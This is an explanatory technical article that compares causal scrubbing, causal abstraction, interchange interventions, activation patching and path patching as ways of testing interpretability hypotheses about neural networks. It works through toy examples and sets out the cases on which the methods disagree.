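# Causal scrubbing compared with causal abstraction, interchange interventions and patching

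## How each method replaces activations to test a claim about a network

Causal scrubbing, causal abstraction, activation patching and path patching are mechanistic interpretability methods for testing claims about how a trained neural network computes its output. A typical claim is that one part of a network checks whether a sentence repeats a name, and that a later part uses the result. In all four methods, a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its internal values (its *activations*) with the values that the same parts take on a different input, and checks how this affects the output. The methods differ in which activations the researcher replaces and in which results support the claim.

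Two research groups did most of the work described here. At Stanford, Geiger, Richardson and Potts used interventions in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) to check whether a language model follows the same causal steps as a short algorithm, and the group later built a formal theory around the idea. At Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), and the organisation published *Causal Scrubbing* later that year.

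### The setup

Every method starts from a *network graph* L, which represents the network as nodes that compute values and edges that pass them on. The same network can be represented by many graphs, as long as each computes the same function. For example, a researcher can treat an attention layer (the part of a language model that moves information between words) as a single node or split it into its attention heads, and can break a sum into its terms.

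Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing also need a *high-level model* H, a small readable graph that is supposed to describe what L does, and a correspondence that pairs each node of H with a node of L. H and the correspondence make up the *hypothesis*. The last requirement is a distribution of inputs, because an explanation that holds on one kind of text can fail on another.

Here is an example, adapted from Redwood Research, that will do for all the methods. L takes in three numbers (z₁, z₂, z₃) and has four nodes:

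- A computes whether z₁ exceeds 3.
- B computes whether z₂ exceeds 3.
- C computes something or other from z₃.
- D receives all three values and outputs "A or B". C's value makes no difference to it.

H has nodes A′, B′ and D′, which compute the same things as A, B and D, and no node for C. So the hypothesis is true, and it should pass any sensible test.

In a real network, nobody would know this in advance. A would be a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, and the researcher would only suspect that it encodes "z₁ exceeds 3", without knowing how. The correspondence pairs A′ with A but doesn't specify which vectors stand for True.

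The *base input* is the input the researcher runs the network on, and the *source input* is the one the replacement activations come from.

| | A | B | D (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (5, 1, 7) | True | False | True |
| Source (2, 6, 4) | False | True | True |

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests the smallest claim of the four methods and usually doesn't use H. The researcher runs L on the source and records one node's activation. They then run L on the base, replace that node's activation with the recorded value, recompute everything downstream, and measure the change in the output.

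Patching A in the example turns it from True to False. B is still False, so the output flips from True to False, which shows that A matters. Patching C doesn't change the output. Patching B turns it from False to True, but the output stays the same because A is already True and "or" needs only one of them. B does matter to this network, but its effect doesn't show up with this pair of inputs. If the roles of the two inputs are reversed, patching B flips the output. Researchers therefore average over many pairs and choose the pairs carefully. Wang and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They took their replacement activations from sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, so that the patch removes the information needed to pick out Mary but keeps the grammar.

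Redwood Research objects to replacing a node's activation with zero or its average because this can put the network into states it never enters on real inputs, with unpredictable effects on performance. The researcher also wants to know whether the node carries information that matters for the task, but these replacements test the slightly different claim that the network could do without the node. An activation from a random other input keeps all the usual properties of that node's activations and loses only its connection to the current input.

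(The vocabulary is a mess. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that some researchers count zeroing and averaging as activation patching and others don't. Here the term covers only replacement by values from another input.)

### Path patching and the treeified graph

Patching a node changes its value for every later node that receives it. Often the claim is narrower, such as that an attention head matters because a particular later head uses its output. Path patching tests this kind of claim by changing the value that the later head receives and leaving it unchanged for the other nodes.

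In the example, the node with several receivers is the input itself, which goes to A, B and C. Written as a formula, with x for the whole input,

L(x) = D( A(x), B(x), C(x) ).

Now give every path from input to output its own copy of the input:

Tree(x₁, x₂, x₃) = D( A(x₁), B(x₂), C(x₃) ).

This is the *treeified graph* of L. It computes the same output as L when all the copies are equal, but a researcher can also set each copy separately. If the researcher replaces every copy with (2, 6, 4), the output stays True. If they replace only x₁, the copy on the path through A, and leave x₂ and x₃ as (5, 1, 7), then A and B are both False and the output is False.

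The copying matters more when nodes in the middle of the network have several receivers, as they nearly always do in language models. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, in which each layer adds its result to a running total:

L(x) = f₁( f₀(x) + x ) + f₀(x) + x.

Here f₀ affects the output twice, once directly and once by way of f₁. Patching f₀ as a node changes both at once. The treeified version has four copies of the input,

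Tree(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁( f₀(x₃) + x₂ ) + f₀(x₁) + x₀,

and replacing x₃ alone tests whether f₁ makes any use of what f₀ computed.

The original procedure of Wang and colleagues reaches the same kind of result without building a tree. It takes a sender (an attention head) and one or more receivers (say, inputs to later heads), and runs the network four times:

1. Run the network on the source input and store the activations.
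2. Run it on the base input and store those too.
3. Run it on the base input again with the sender set to its source value and every other attention head frozen at its base value. Record what the receivers would now compute.
4. Run it on the base input once more, with the receivers set to the recorded values and everything after them recomputed as normal. Measure the change in the output.

The freezing in the third run is what isolates the path. Without it, the sender could influence a receiver by way of some third head, and the researcher would credit the direct connection with an indirect effect. (The simpler layers between attention heads do recompute in that run, so a "direct" path in this sense may still pass through them.)

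Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method from single connections to any set of paths. The researcher declares some paths important and feeds them the base input. All the other paths get the same source input. The score is the average difference between the original output and the output after patching, and a perfect claim scores zero. This tests a claim about where in the network the behaviour happens, but not what any part computes, so a set of important paths could pass even if nobody knows what information they carry.

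### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

An ablation is any experiment that knocks out part of a network. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, H. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues observe that ablations suit claims about which components matter, but not claims about what information each component processes.

Causal abstraction gives a strict definition of what it is for H to describe L correctly. The idea underneath, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) presents it, is that a network has a given causal structure if the right counterfactual statements are true of it, statements of the form "had this value been different, that one would have been different too". So write L(x; I←i) for the state of all of L's nodes when it runs on input x with the nodes I held at the values i, and write τ for the *alignment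 map*, the function that translates activations of L into values of H's variables. The definition in Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, then comes to this:

τ( L(x; I←i) ) = H( τ(x); τ(I←i) ), for every input x and every intervention I←i.

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates first and intervenes on H. If the two always agree, H is a causal abstraction of L. (Mathematicians say that the two operations commute.)

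τ is easy to define for inputs and outputs, because people chose how to encode the inputs and how to read the outputs. It is harder to define for the nodes in between, because somebody would have to say whether each vector that A might hold means True or False, and that is most of what the researcher was trying to find out.

Interchange interventions let a researcher set A to "whatever means False" without knowing which vector that is. The researcher runs L on a source input where z₁ is 3 or less and copies A's activation, then runs H on the same input and copies the value of A′. The two interventions match by construction, so the researcher doesn't have to specify τ. In the 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues spell out the map this procedure assumes, which translates an activation into the value H has on the input that produced it. No such map exists if two inputs give A the same activation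 but give A′ different values. In that case, though, H isn't an abstraction of L under that correspondence anyway.

This handles the interventions, but the condition also uses τ to compare results, and after an intervention the intermediate nodes hold new values that need translating again. In practice, researchers skip the intermediate nodes and compare only the final outputs, where the translation is known. This test is weaker than the definition requires, so some odd hypotheses pass.

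On the example, with base (5, 1, 7), source (2, 6, 4) and a swap at A:

- In H, A′ becomes False, B′ remains False, and D′ goes from True to False.
- In L, A takes the activation it has on (2, 6, 4), and the output goes from True to False.

The outputs agree, so this swap is evidence for the hypothesis. The operation on the network is the same as in the activation patch above, but H adds a specific prediction, which can be much more precise than "the output will change". In the running example from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that some location holds the sum of the first two. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), a swap at that location should make the network output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which isn't the right answer for either input.

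*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which L and H give the same output. For swaps at A,

IIA = the probability, over bases b and sources s, that L(b; A←A(s)) and H(b; A′←A′(s)) have the same output.

A researcher can also swap several nodes at once, each with its own source. If the base and sources are all the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, which is how often L and H agree without intervention.

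A high IIA can be weak evidence for a hypothesis, because many swaps don't change H's output. Suppose z₁ and z₂ each exceed 3 on half of all inputs, independently. Then a swap at A′ changes H's output only when the two inputs differ on A′ and the base has B′ False, which happens a quarter of the time. If the network gets every answer right, a hypothesis that pairs A′ with a node that has no effect on the output still scores 75%. Geiger and colleagues accounted for this in 2021 by marking as "impactful" the pairs of inputs for which the swap changes H's output, and requiring at least one such pair in any set of examples on which they counted H as an abstraction of the network.

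A low IIA also needs care, because it counts against H *together with a correspondence*. In an example from the 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues, a tiny network correctly computes "p and q" from two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its two hidden values are h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and it outputs True when they add up to more than 1.8. The natural hypothesis is that h₁ holds p and h₂ holds q. To test it, a researcher runs the network on base (0, 1) but gives h₁ its value from source (1, 1), and makes the matching change to p in H. H now has p and q both true and outputs True, but the network's hidden values add up to about 1.54, so it outputs False. The hypothesis fails because the hidden values are p and q rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and rotates back, the network and H always agree. The paper's method, *distributed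 alignment search*, uses gradient descent to look for such rotations. The Stanford AI Lab calls the number of possible correspondences in a large network astronomical, so some search of this kind is hard to avoid.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing starts from the same components but uses H only to determine which replacements in L should be harmless, without intervening on H. The algorithm then makes as many of those replacements as it can in the same run.

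The method explains the average of some measured quantity, usually the network's *loss* (a penalty for wrong answers). So the graph gets another node, placed after D, to compare D's value with the correct label. Because D is no longer the last node, the algorithm can replace its activation too.

Each run begins with a random *reference input* from the dataset and works backwards from the loss node. At every node it does the following:

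1. Take each node that feeds the current one and that H also shows as feeding it. Draw a new input on which H gives that node's counterpart the same value as on the current reference. Move to that node, with the new input as its reference, and start again from this step.
2. For the other nodes that feed the current one, which the hypothesis treats as unimportant, draw a single random input and use the activations they have on it.
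3. Compute the current node from the values collected in this way, and pass the result forward.

The recursion stops at the input nodes, which simply return their values on the reference they received.

In the second step, all the unimportant nodes that feed into the same node share one random input. If each had its own, the result would depend on how the researcher drew L. For example, an attention layer drawn as one node would get one random input, while the same layer drawn as twelve heads would get twelve. Sharing one input per receiving node removes this dependence. When Geiger and colleagues restate the algorithm in 2025, they instead draw a separate input for each unimportant node, which is a slightly different test.

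With the same pair of inputs, the reference is now (5, 1, 7), which has the label True. The algorithm could not give A its activation from (2, 6, 4) while leaving D's other inputs as they are, because A′ is True on one of the pair and False on the other. The hypothesis therefore gives no reason to expect this swap to be harmless, and the activation patch showed that it isn't. The algorithm can make the swap at D, because D′ is True on both.

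Say the algorithm draws (2, 6, 4) for D. It doesn't simply copy D's activation from that input. It goes on to rebuild D from parts, with (2, 6, 4) as the new reference:

- For A it needs an input on which A′ is False, as it is on (2, 6, 4). Say it draws (1, 8, 9).
- For B it needs one on which B′ is True. Say (7, 5, 2).
- For C any input will do. Say (6, 2, 3).

The algorithm then also splits up the inputs to A and B. In H only z₁ feeds A′, so A gets z₁ = 1 with z₂ and z₃ from another random input. Likewise, B gets z₂ = 5 with z₁ and z₃ from another random input. A is now False, B and D are True, and the loss is unchanged. The algorithm wouldn't have made A False without also changing B, but it could here because B became True in the same step.

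By the end, nothing that D receives comes from the original reference, and the network is in effect running on pieces of half a dozen inputs. A wrong hypothesis would show up here. Suppose A really tested whether z₁ + z₃ exceeds 10. On (5, 1, 7), A would still be True, because the sum is 12. But scrubbing keeps z₁ = 5 and redraws z₃. If the new z₃ is 2, the sum is 7, so A becomes False when it should be True, and the loss goes up whenever B is also False.

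The *scrubbed expectation* is the average of the measured quantity over many such runs. The researcher compares it with the average from runs without replacements, and the two should be about equal if the hypothesis is good. Because both averages are over the whole dataset, errors in opposite directions can cancel. The recursion follows each path from output to input separately, so it works on the treeified graph without constructing it explicitly. Treating the paths separately makes the test stricter in some respects and can make it much slower.

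The algorithm can only draw inputs from the dataset. If H's variables are so fine-grained that no two inputs have the same values for them, it has no other input to swap in.

So opposite results support the hypothesis in the two methods that use H. With base (5, 1, 7) and source (2, 6, 4), an interchange intervention at A supports it because the output changes to False, as expected under H. Causal scrubbing with the same two inputs supports it because the output stays True.

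## Which hypotheses one method accepts and another rejects

Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, at first thought such contrasts were superficial. In an early comment, Jenner listed four differences between causal scrubbing and the Stanford group's method, and saw them as different ways of implementing "fundamentally the same idea". The Stanford method compares the output of L with the output of H, so both outputs must be of the same type. Its swaps can change the values in H. At the time, it also swapped only one node at a time and scored a hypothesis by the largest set of inputs on which the hypothesis held perfectly. Nora Belrose replied that after *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023), a newer paper from the same group, the only one of the four differences left was that interchange interventions are allowed to change the output, while scrubbing's swaps are not.

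Jenner came to think that this remaining difference was bigger than it had seemed. Scrubbing runs only the harmless subset of interchange interventions, but it isn't simply a weaker test, because it runs them on the treeified graph, which allows combinations of inputs that the ordinary graph rules out. By June, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) had collected several hypotheses on which the methods disagree, in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, though they still expected similar results most of the time in practice. Garriga-Alonso had also co-written the work on causal scrubbing, and the comparison included a third method, Jenner's own.

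### Locally consistent abstractions

A *locally consistent abstraction* is an H that matches L one step at a time. The idea comes from Jenner's *Research agenda* (2023), which treats an abstraction of a program as a way of discarding part of its memory. As in causal abstraction, the order of running and translating shouldn't matter, but here this applies to each step separately.

In a neural network, the steps are the nodes. Write f for the function that computes a node of H from the nodes that feed it, and g for the function that computes its partner in L. The condition at each node of H is

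f( τ(v) ) = τ( g(v) ),

where v stands for the values that feed the partner node. For D in the running example, the researcher can translate the activations of A and B into True or False and apply "or", or can run D on the activations and translate the result. The two should agree.

This test checks only the immediate children of the nodes whose values the researcher sets. Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing check only the final output, however many steps away it is, and full causal abstraction checks every node.

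The local test needs an explicit τ at each node. Researchers can learn τ from data, and H passes if any τ satisfies the condition. But τ must leave values unchanged at the output. Otherwise it could map every output to the same value, and there would be nothing for H to explain.

### What implies what

A true causal abstraction passes both the interchange test and the local test, because each checks only part of what the definition requires. For any other pair of methods, Jenner and colleagues expect each method to accept some hypotheses that the other rejects. They say "probably" because they hadn't formally written down a counterexample for every pair.

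(An earlier result from Geiger's group might seem to contradict this: an IIA of 100% does make H a causal abstraction. But that result covers an H with one intermediate node, and it doesn't extend to an H with several.)

| Hypothesis | Full causal abstraction | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes of H only store their inputs | fails | fails | passes | fails |
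| H has invented parts that don't affect its output | fails | passes | passes | fails |
| H goes wrong only when three inputs mix | depends on the values tested | passes | fails | passes |
| Errors cancel on average | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| H leaves out one of two identical circuits | fails | fails | fails | often passes |
| H treats a node as fixed because it never varies on the data | can fail | can fail | can fail | can pass |
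| Five-node majority | fails | passes with single swaps, fails with several | fails | fails |

### Empty explanations and invented parts

An H could have one node for every node of L, with each node storing whatever it receives. On (5, 1, 7), D′ then holds the whole input, and no other input gives it the same value. Scrubbing can't replace anything, so every run is an ordinary run. The scrubbed expectation therefore equals the original, and H gets a perfect score even though it explains nothing. The other methods reject H because it outputs stored numbers, while L outputs True or False.

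Interchange interventions would accept H if only its last node were changed, so that it took the stored inputs and computed from them whatever L would have computed. After a swap at A, A′ would hold (2, 6, 4) while B′ and C′ still held (5, 1, 7), and D′ could compute L's output from these values. IIA would be 100%, but we would learn nothing about A. Full causal abstraction and local consistency would still reject this version of H, because no τ can recover (2, 6, 4) from an activation that only encodes True or False.

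Jenny Nitishinskaya, who also co-authored causal scrubbing, replied in a comment on the comparison that the restriction to swaps that leave H unchanged isn't fundamental to the method. No one had yet written up a version without it. Such a version would presumably have to take its predictions from H's output, as interchange interventions do. Scrubbing never compares the outputs of H and L, so at present H can output True or False while L outputs a loss.

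Redwood Research also doesn't expect scrubbing to reject empty explanations. In its appendix, it allows a researcher to replace L with anything that computes the same function, even a lookup table, and describes scrubbing as a check on whether a given interpretation is faithful. It prefers more specific explanations, other things being equal, but doesn't define "more specific".

Interchange interventions and scrubbing can both accept a hypothesis with invented parts, because both check only outputs. In the running example, C has no effect on the output. If we add a node C′ to H that tests whether z₃ is prime, and D′ ignores it, a swap at C changes neither output, so the interchange test passes. Scrubbing must now preserve whether z₃ is prime when it redraws the input for C, but this restriction doesn't affect the output either. In the extreme case where L and H always output the same constant,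 both methods accept H whatever circuit it contains.

The local test and full causal abstraction reject the prime-number node unless C's activation separates primes from other numbers. Jenner and colleagues suggest that a preference for simpler explanations might rule out such parts in advance, but they don't know whether it would close the gap completely.

### What treeifying adds

So far scrubbing looks like the most lenient test, but on the treeified graph it can also be the strictest. Take a small graph in which the input x feeds Q and R, Q also feeds R, and both feed the output S:

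L(x) = S( Q(x), R(x, Q(x)) ).

There are three paths from input to output, so the treeified version has three copies of the input:

Tree(x₁, x₂, x₃) = S( Q(x₁), R(x₂, Q(x₃)) ).

Scrubbing can make all three copies different, while interchange interventions on the ordinary graph let at most two different inputs reach S. A swap at Q changes Q in both places, so x₁ = x₃. A swap at R gives R the value it has on a single source input, so x₂ = x₃, whatever the researcher does to Q.

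Suppose, as a contrived example, that every input carries a serial number, and that Q and R pass on the serial numbers they receive along with the useful information. S gives the right answer unless it receives three different serial numbers. An H that leaves out the serial numbers gets an IIA of 100%, even with several swaps at once. But scrubbing can give S three different serial numbers, which makes the output wrong. Whether this is a fault in H depends on whether we care about states that L never reaches in an ordinary run.

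This case is also relevant to the word "probably". Read literally, the definition of causal abstraction covers every intervention, including one that sets R to a value containing two different serial numbers, and H fails under that intervention. In general, if the condition holds for every possible value, each step of H matches the corresponding step of L whatever inputs it receives, and copying nodes can't create a mismatch. An H that meets this condition would also pass scrubbing, provided its output is the same as L's, which would be an implication the authors don't list. Their claim that scrubbing can reject a causal abstraction seems to hold only if interventions are limited to values from real inputs, the only values researchers can generate with interchange interventions.

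Nitishinskaya sees treeifying as a way to express more hypotheses rather than to make the test stricter. For example, it lets a researcher specify that head 0 in layer 0 matters only for head 5 in layer 1. On the ordinary graph, the hypothesis would have to treat the head as important or unimportant everywhere. That is a good reason to treeify, but treeifying still makes the test stricter. In the serial-number case, it changes the verdict even though the hypothesis stays the same.

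The same exchange covered how researchers draw L, which Jenner and colleagues had set aside as a separate question from the choice of method. Nitishinskaya thought the two were closely related, because users of scrubbing routinely redraw the network. They split a head's output into subspaces, or write it as a simple function plus an error term, and there is no reason to think that heads are the right unit. Jenner agreed that treeifying allows more precise hypotheses but was unsure about redrawing, because if any graph with the same outputs is allowed, a hypothesis about one of those graphs is no longer a precise claim about the original computation.

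Nitishinskaya answered that the original computation may not have a canonical graph, and that the graph mainly provides causal relationships and smaller pieces to reason about. She conceded that some applications need limits on redrawing the graph, for instance when it matters that a single internal value lies upstream of all of a system's sensors.

### Which swaps to run

Nitishinskaya also complained that the comparison leaves out how scrubbing selects its swaps. An interchange intervention is a kind of experiment, and scrubbing specifies which ones to run, a choice the researcher would otherwise have to make.

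Redwood Research proves that, under its choice, the values entering each node of H have the same joint distribution as they have on ordinary data. It also proves that, subject to that constraint, the copies of the input are as random as possible (their joint distribution has maximum entropy). So scrubbing destroys every correlation that the hypothesis doesn't require it to keep.

Making every swap that a hypothesis permits isn't obviously the best way to test it. In a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research described scrubbing as a way to compute one particularly aggressive prediction of a hypothesis, namely that making all the permitted swaps won't affect the average output. If the hypothesis is true, any smaller set of permitted swaps shouldn't affect it either, so a researcher could just as well look for the set that makes the hypothesis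 look worst. As far as Shlegeris could tell, this amounts to letting an adversary propose a second hypothesis and then making only the swaps that both permit.

### Averages and individual inputs

Scrubbing compares two averages over the dataset:

| E[original] − E[scrubbed] |.

The other methods work out an error for each input and average the errors, which for outputs gives something like

E[ | output of L − output predicted by H | ].

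The second quantity is zero only if there are essentially no errors, so cancellation can't rescue a wrong hypothesis as it can under scrubbing.

Redwood Research chose to compare averages because comparing behaviour input by input would force researchers to explain any noise in a network's behaviour. They would even have to explain the behaviour of a network with random weights that does nothing interesting.

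A reader of the appendix objected with an example. Suppose a network computes sin x, and the researcher measures its squared error on data where every label is 0. If scrubbing under some hypothesis turns the output into cos x, the average error is the same, although the network now computes a different function. One of the Redwood authors answered that the output wouldn't settle the matter either. A network could compute

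sin x + sin x − sin x,

and a hypothesis that mentions only the first term would match the output on every input while missing two components. (Scrubbing as described above would miss them too, because the two neglected terms feed the same node. They share a random input and cancel.)

The rest of the scrubbing algorithm does not depend on averaging. Jenner regards the existing combinations as largely historical accidents. A researcher could just as well use treeified graphs and compute an error for each input.

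### Where the local test is laxer

Suppose L contains two copies of the same circuit and outputs their average, and H contains only one. On any real input the copies agree, so H gives the right output, and the local test will often accept it. An interchange intervention reveals the second copy. If the circuit gives 4 on the base and 10 on the source, swapping the source value into the first copy makes L output 7, while H predicts 10. Scrubbing treats the second copy as unimportant and gives it a random input, which also corrupts the output.

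The result depends on how the researcher samples values for the local test. The two copies always agree if they take their values from the same input, but if each takes its value from a separate input, the average no longer matches H and the test fails.

Under either kind of sampling, the local test can miss the effect of a node that never varies on the data. Suppose a node of L checks whether two earlier nodes agree, which they do on the whole dataset, and H treats the checking node as fixed. An interchange intervention that swaps one of the earlier nodes can make them disagree, and the changed value passes on to the output. The local test can produce the same disagreement by sampling the two earlier nodes separately, but τ can map both of the checking node's values to the same value, so there is no error at that step. For the next node, the test takes fresh activations from real inputs,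 so the disagreement does not carry over.

### One swap at a time

Early versions of the Stanford method changed one node of H at a time. Jenner and colleagues found a network with five intermediate nodes that shows why this isn't enough. All five nodes of L compute the same thing, whether x lies between 5 and 10, and L outputs the majority verdict. H has a different story for each:

- two nodes test whether x is at least 5
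- two test whether x is at most 10
- one tests whether x lies between 5 and 10
- the output is True if at least four of them are True.

Swapping one node of L never changes the majority, and it never changes the output of H either. At least four nodes stay True if the base lies between 5 and 10, and at least two stay False otherwise. So H gets a perfect score even though four of its five nodes are wrong.

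Two swaps are enough to show that H and L differ. If the base is 1 and both "at least 5" nodes take their values from source 7, four nodes in H are True and its output is True, while only two of the five nodes in L are True and its output is False.

Causal scrubbing also rejects this H. Suppose the dataset is 1, 7 and 18, each equally likely. Counting True as 1, the average output of L is 1/3. For references 1 and 18, the permitted swaps always leave at least three nodes of L False, so L outputs False. For reference 7, the "at least 5" nodes may take their values from 7 or 18, and the "at most 10" nodes from 7 or 1. Each of these four nodes is True half the time, and the fifth is always True. L outputs True if at least two of the four are True, which has probability 11/16. The scrubbed average is a third of that, 11/48, which is well below 1/3. The newer versions of the Stanford method, which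 allow several swaps at once, also reject this H.

### Cost and compounding error

The copies that make scrubbing stricter also make it slow. In the two-layer network from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the treeified graph had four copies of the input. Each further layer of that kind doubles the number, so ten layers give 1,024 copies and thirty give more than a billion. Parts that are unimportant under H need only one input each, so the compute needed for a scrubbed run depends on the size of H and can grow exponentially with it.

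One run with interchange interventions on the ordinary graph takes linear time, but there are exponentially many combinations of nodes to swap, so a researcher can only sample some of them. Jenner and colleagues think a fairly small sample is plausibly good enough, but they aren't sure how much of the benefit it would keep. They are equally unsure about a form of scrubbing that reduces computation by following only a random part of the tree.

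The local test is also linear, apart from the work of finding τ, which may be small if a linear map is enough. In the worst case, finding τ is infeasible. Suppose a node of L holds a version of the input scrambled by a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and the corresponding node in H holds the plain input. Then τ has to reverse the scrambling.

The methods also differ on imperfect hypotheses. Suppose L simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, with 64-bit numbers, and H is the same simulation with 32-bit numbers. The local test starts each step from L's own values and adds up the small rounding errors, so H does well. Under interchange interventions or scrubbing, the errors build up from step to step, and after a long enough simulation H looks completely wrong. The local test's result is surely more useful to a researcher who wants to know what algorithm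 L runs, although H is useless for predicting where the pendulum ends up.

### Whether the strictest test is the best one

A researcher could accept only hypotheses that pass every test, or require full causal abstraction on the treeified graph. Erik Jenner doubts that such a strict standard is the right goal. A stricter test makes an acceptable explanation harder to find, and the explanation may have to cover more of the network. It might also generalise better to unfamiliar inputs, but nobody knows to what extent. The case for checking distant effects is strong if the researcher plans to edit activations, because editing is itself an intervention, but much weaker if they only want to predict what the network will do on new inputs.

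A strict test could do harm in *mechanistic anomaly detection*, where researchers fit an explanation to a network's behaviour on normal inputs and raise an alarm when the explanation stops working. If the test forces the explanation to include every mechanism in the network, the explanation may include the one that should have set off the alarm.

Jenner was also unsure which mechanisms the strict tests should count as important. Full causal abstraction requires H to contain every mechanism that is important for the output. But if the aim is to explain behaviour on a particular set of inputs, and nobody will intervene on the network, it isn't clear that the second of two identical circuits is important.

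## Whether the methods test faithfulness in the same sense

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the process that actually produces a network's behaviour. In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues argue that it comes in degrees, and that the right way to measure it depends on what the explanation is for. Safety may demand a perfect explanation on some inputs and only a rough one on others. They therefore define a whole family of scores. To get a number, a researcher has to choose:

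- a similarity measure Sim, which compares the state of L after an intervention, translated by τ, with the state of H after the matching intervention
- a probability distribution P over interventions
- a statistic S, such as the average or the worst case, which turns all the comparisons into one number.

If L_I is the state of L after intervention I, and H_I the state of H after the matching one, the score is

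S over I drawn from P of Sim( τ(L_I), H_I ).

In one of their examples, L adds whole numbers, H adds only multiples of ten, and τ rounds everything down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 25, L gives 42, which rounds to 40, but H adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. H is 10 too low whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more. That happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5. The same L and H get different scores if the statistic, the similarity measure or P changes. With the worst case as the statistic, the error is 10. With exact agreement as the similarity measure, H is right 55% of the time, and if P contains only numbers that end in 0 to 4, H is always right.

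### Fitting the methods into one formula

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the case where Sim is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't, P covers interchange interventions, and S is the average.

An activation patch is usually an interchange intervention on L with no corresponding intervention on H. But Geiger and colleagues identify a small H for one common use of patching, *causal mediation analysis*, which measures how much of the input's effect on the output passes through some component Z. If all of it does, the chain "input → Z → output" is a causal abstraction of L. In the running example, with base (5, 1, 7), source (2, 6, 4) and True counted as 1, replacing the whole input leaves the output at 1, so the total effect is 0. Replacing only A changes the output to 0, so the effect through A is −1. The two effects differ, so A alone can't serve as Z in that chain. A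 and B together can, because the output depends on nothing else.

Path patching is a *recursive* interchange intervention, a kind that can copy values from runs in which the researcher has already intervened, as well as from unmodified runs on source inputs. In a path patch, the receiver's new value comes from the run with the patched sender. H has no variable for what the sender passes on, so the claim is still only about location.

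### H and H* in causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing is the difficult case because it never intervenes on H, so interventions on L have no counterpart in H. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe scrubbing as a test of a different model, H*, which has three variables: the input, whether the network has been scrubbed, and the output. Under H*, scrubbing makes no difference to the behaviour. All the content of H is encoded in P, the distribution over interventions.

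On this reading, scrubbing tests whether the information named by H is sufficient for the behaviour. It keeps that information, randomises the rest and checks whether the behaviour persists. It doesn't test whether H's variables have the causal roles that H gives them. Suppose a researcher changes D′ in the running example from "A′ or B′" to "neither A′ nor B′". H now gives the wrong answer on every input, and its IIA drops to 0%. Its scrubbing score doesn't change, because any two inputs with the same value for "or" also have the same value for "neither".

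The version of the algorithm that they translate isn't quite Redwood Research's, however. Comparing it with the original pseudocode turns up three real differences and one apparent one:

- Besides drawing a separate input for each unimportant node, the 2025 version scrubs those nodes too, so even an unimportant activation can be a patchwork of many inputs. This can change the verdict. If a hypothesis mentions only the first term of sin x + sin x − sin x, the two neglected terms no longer cancel. They become sin a − sin b for two random inputs, and the output changes.
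- For each important node, Redwood Research draws an input that agrees with the reference on that node's counterpart in H. The 2025 version draws one that agrees on the *receiving* node and hands it to all the important nodes that feed it. This looks like a different rule, but each of those nodes then makes its own draw, so the result is the same.
- Redwood Research draws inputs from the dataset, while the 2025 version draws them from all possible inputs.
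- The 2025 version counts how often the output stays the same, which rules out cancellation. Redwood Research compares average losses.

The average-loss version also fits the general formula if Sim is the signed change in loss and S is the absolute value of the average. So the point about H* holds for both versions.

Redwood Research's account of the test is compatible with this. In its proofs, each node of H sorts the dataset into *equivalence classes*, groups of inputs that give the node the same value. Under the hypothesis, inputs in the same group are interchangeable at that node. "True" and "False" are only names for the groups, so swapping them does not affect the test.

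The tests differ in more than name, because scrubbing preserves the joint distribution of the values that enter each node of H, and an interchange intervention can change it. Suppose that A and B always agree on the dataset, that D computes "A and B", and that D′ computes "A′ or B′". Scrubbing never gives D one True and one False, so H passes. An interchange intervention at A produces that combination, and then H outputs True while L outputs False. This difference matters to the researcher only if someone will change A without changing B.

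The same constraint appears in Redwood Research's maximum-entropy theorem, which shows that scrubbing otherwise makes the copies of the input as random as possible. The proof starts at the output and works back through the tree one node at a time. Let u be the values entering a node, y the node's output, and v the values on the other branches. Since u determines y,

entropy(u, v) = entropy(y, v) + entropy(u given y) − I(u; v given y),

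where I is the information that u and v share once y is known. The constraint fixes the middle term, and the previous step of the proof has already made the first as large as possible. Scrubbing draws each branch separately, which makes the last term zero, so the total can't be any larger.

The entropy of the scrubbed inputs therefore equals the entropy of H's output plus the information that H's nodes discard. If A′ and B′ are independent and each True half the time, together they carry 2 bits. D′ carries about 0.81 bits, so it discards about 1.19 bits, which scrubbing fills in at random. If H stores everything, it discards nothing, so scrubbing leaves the network unchanged.

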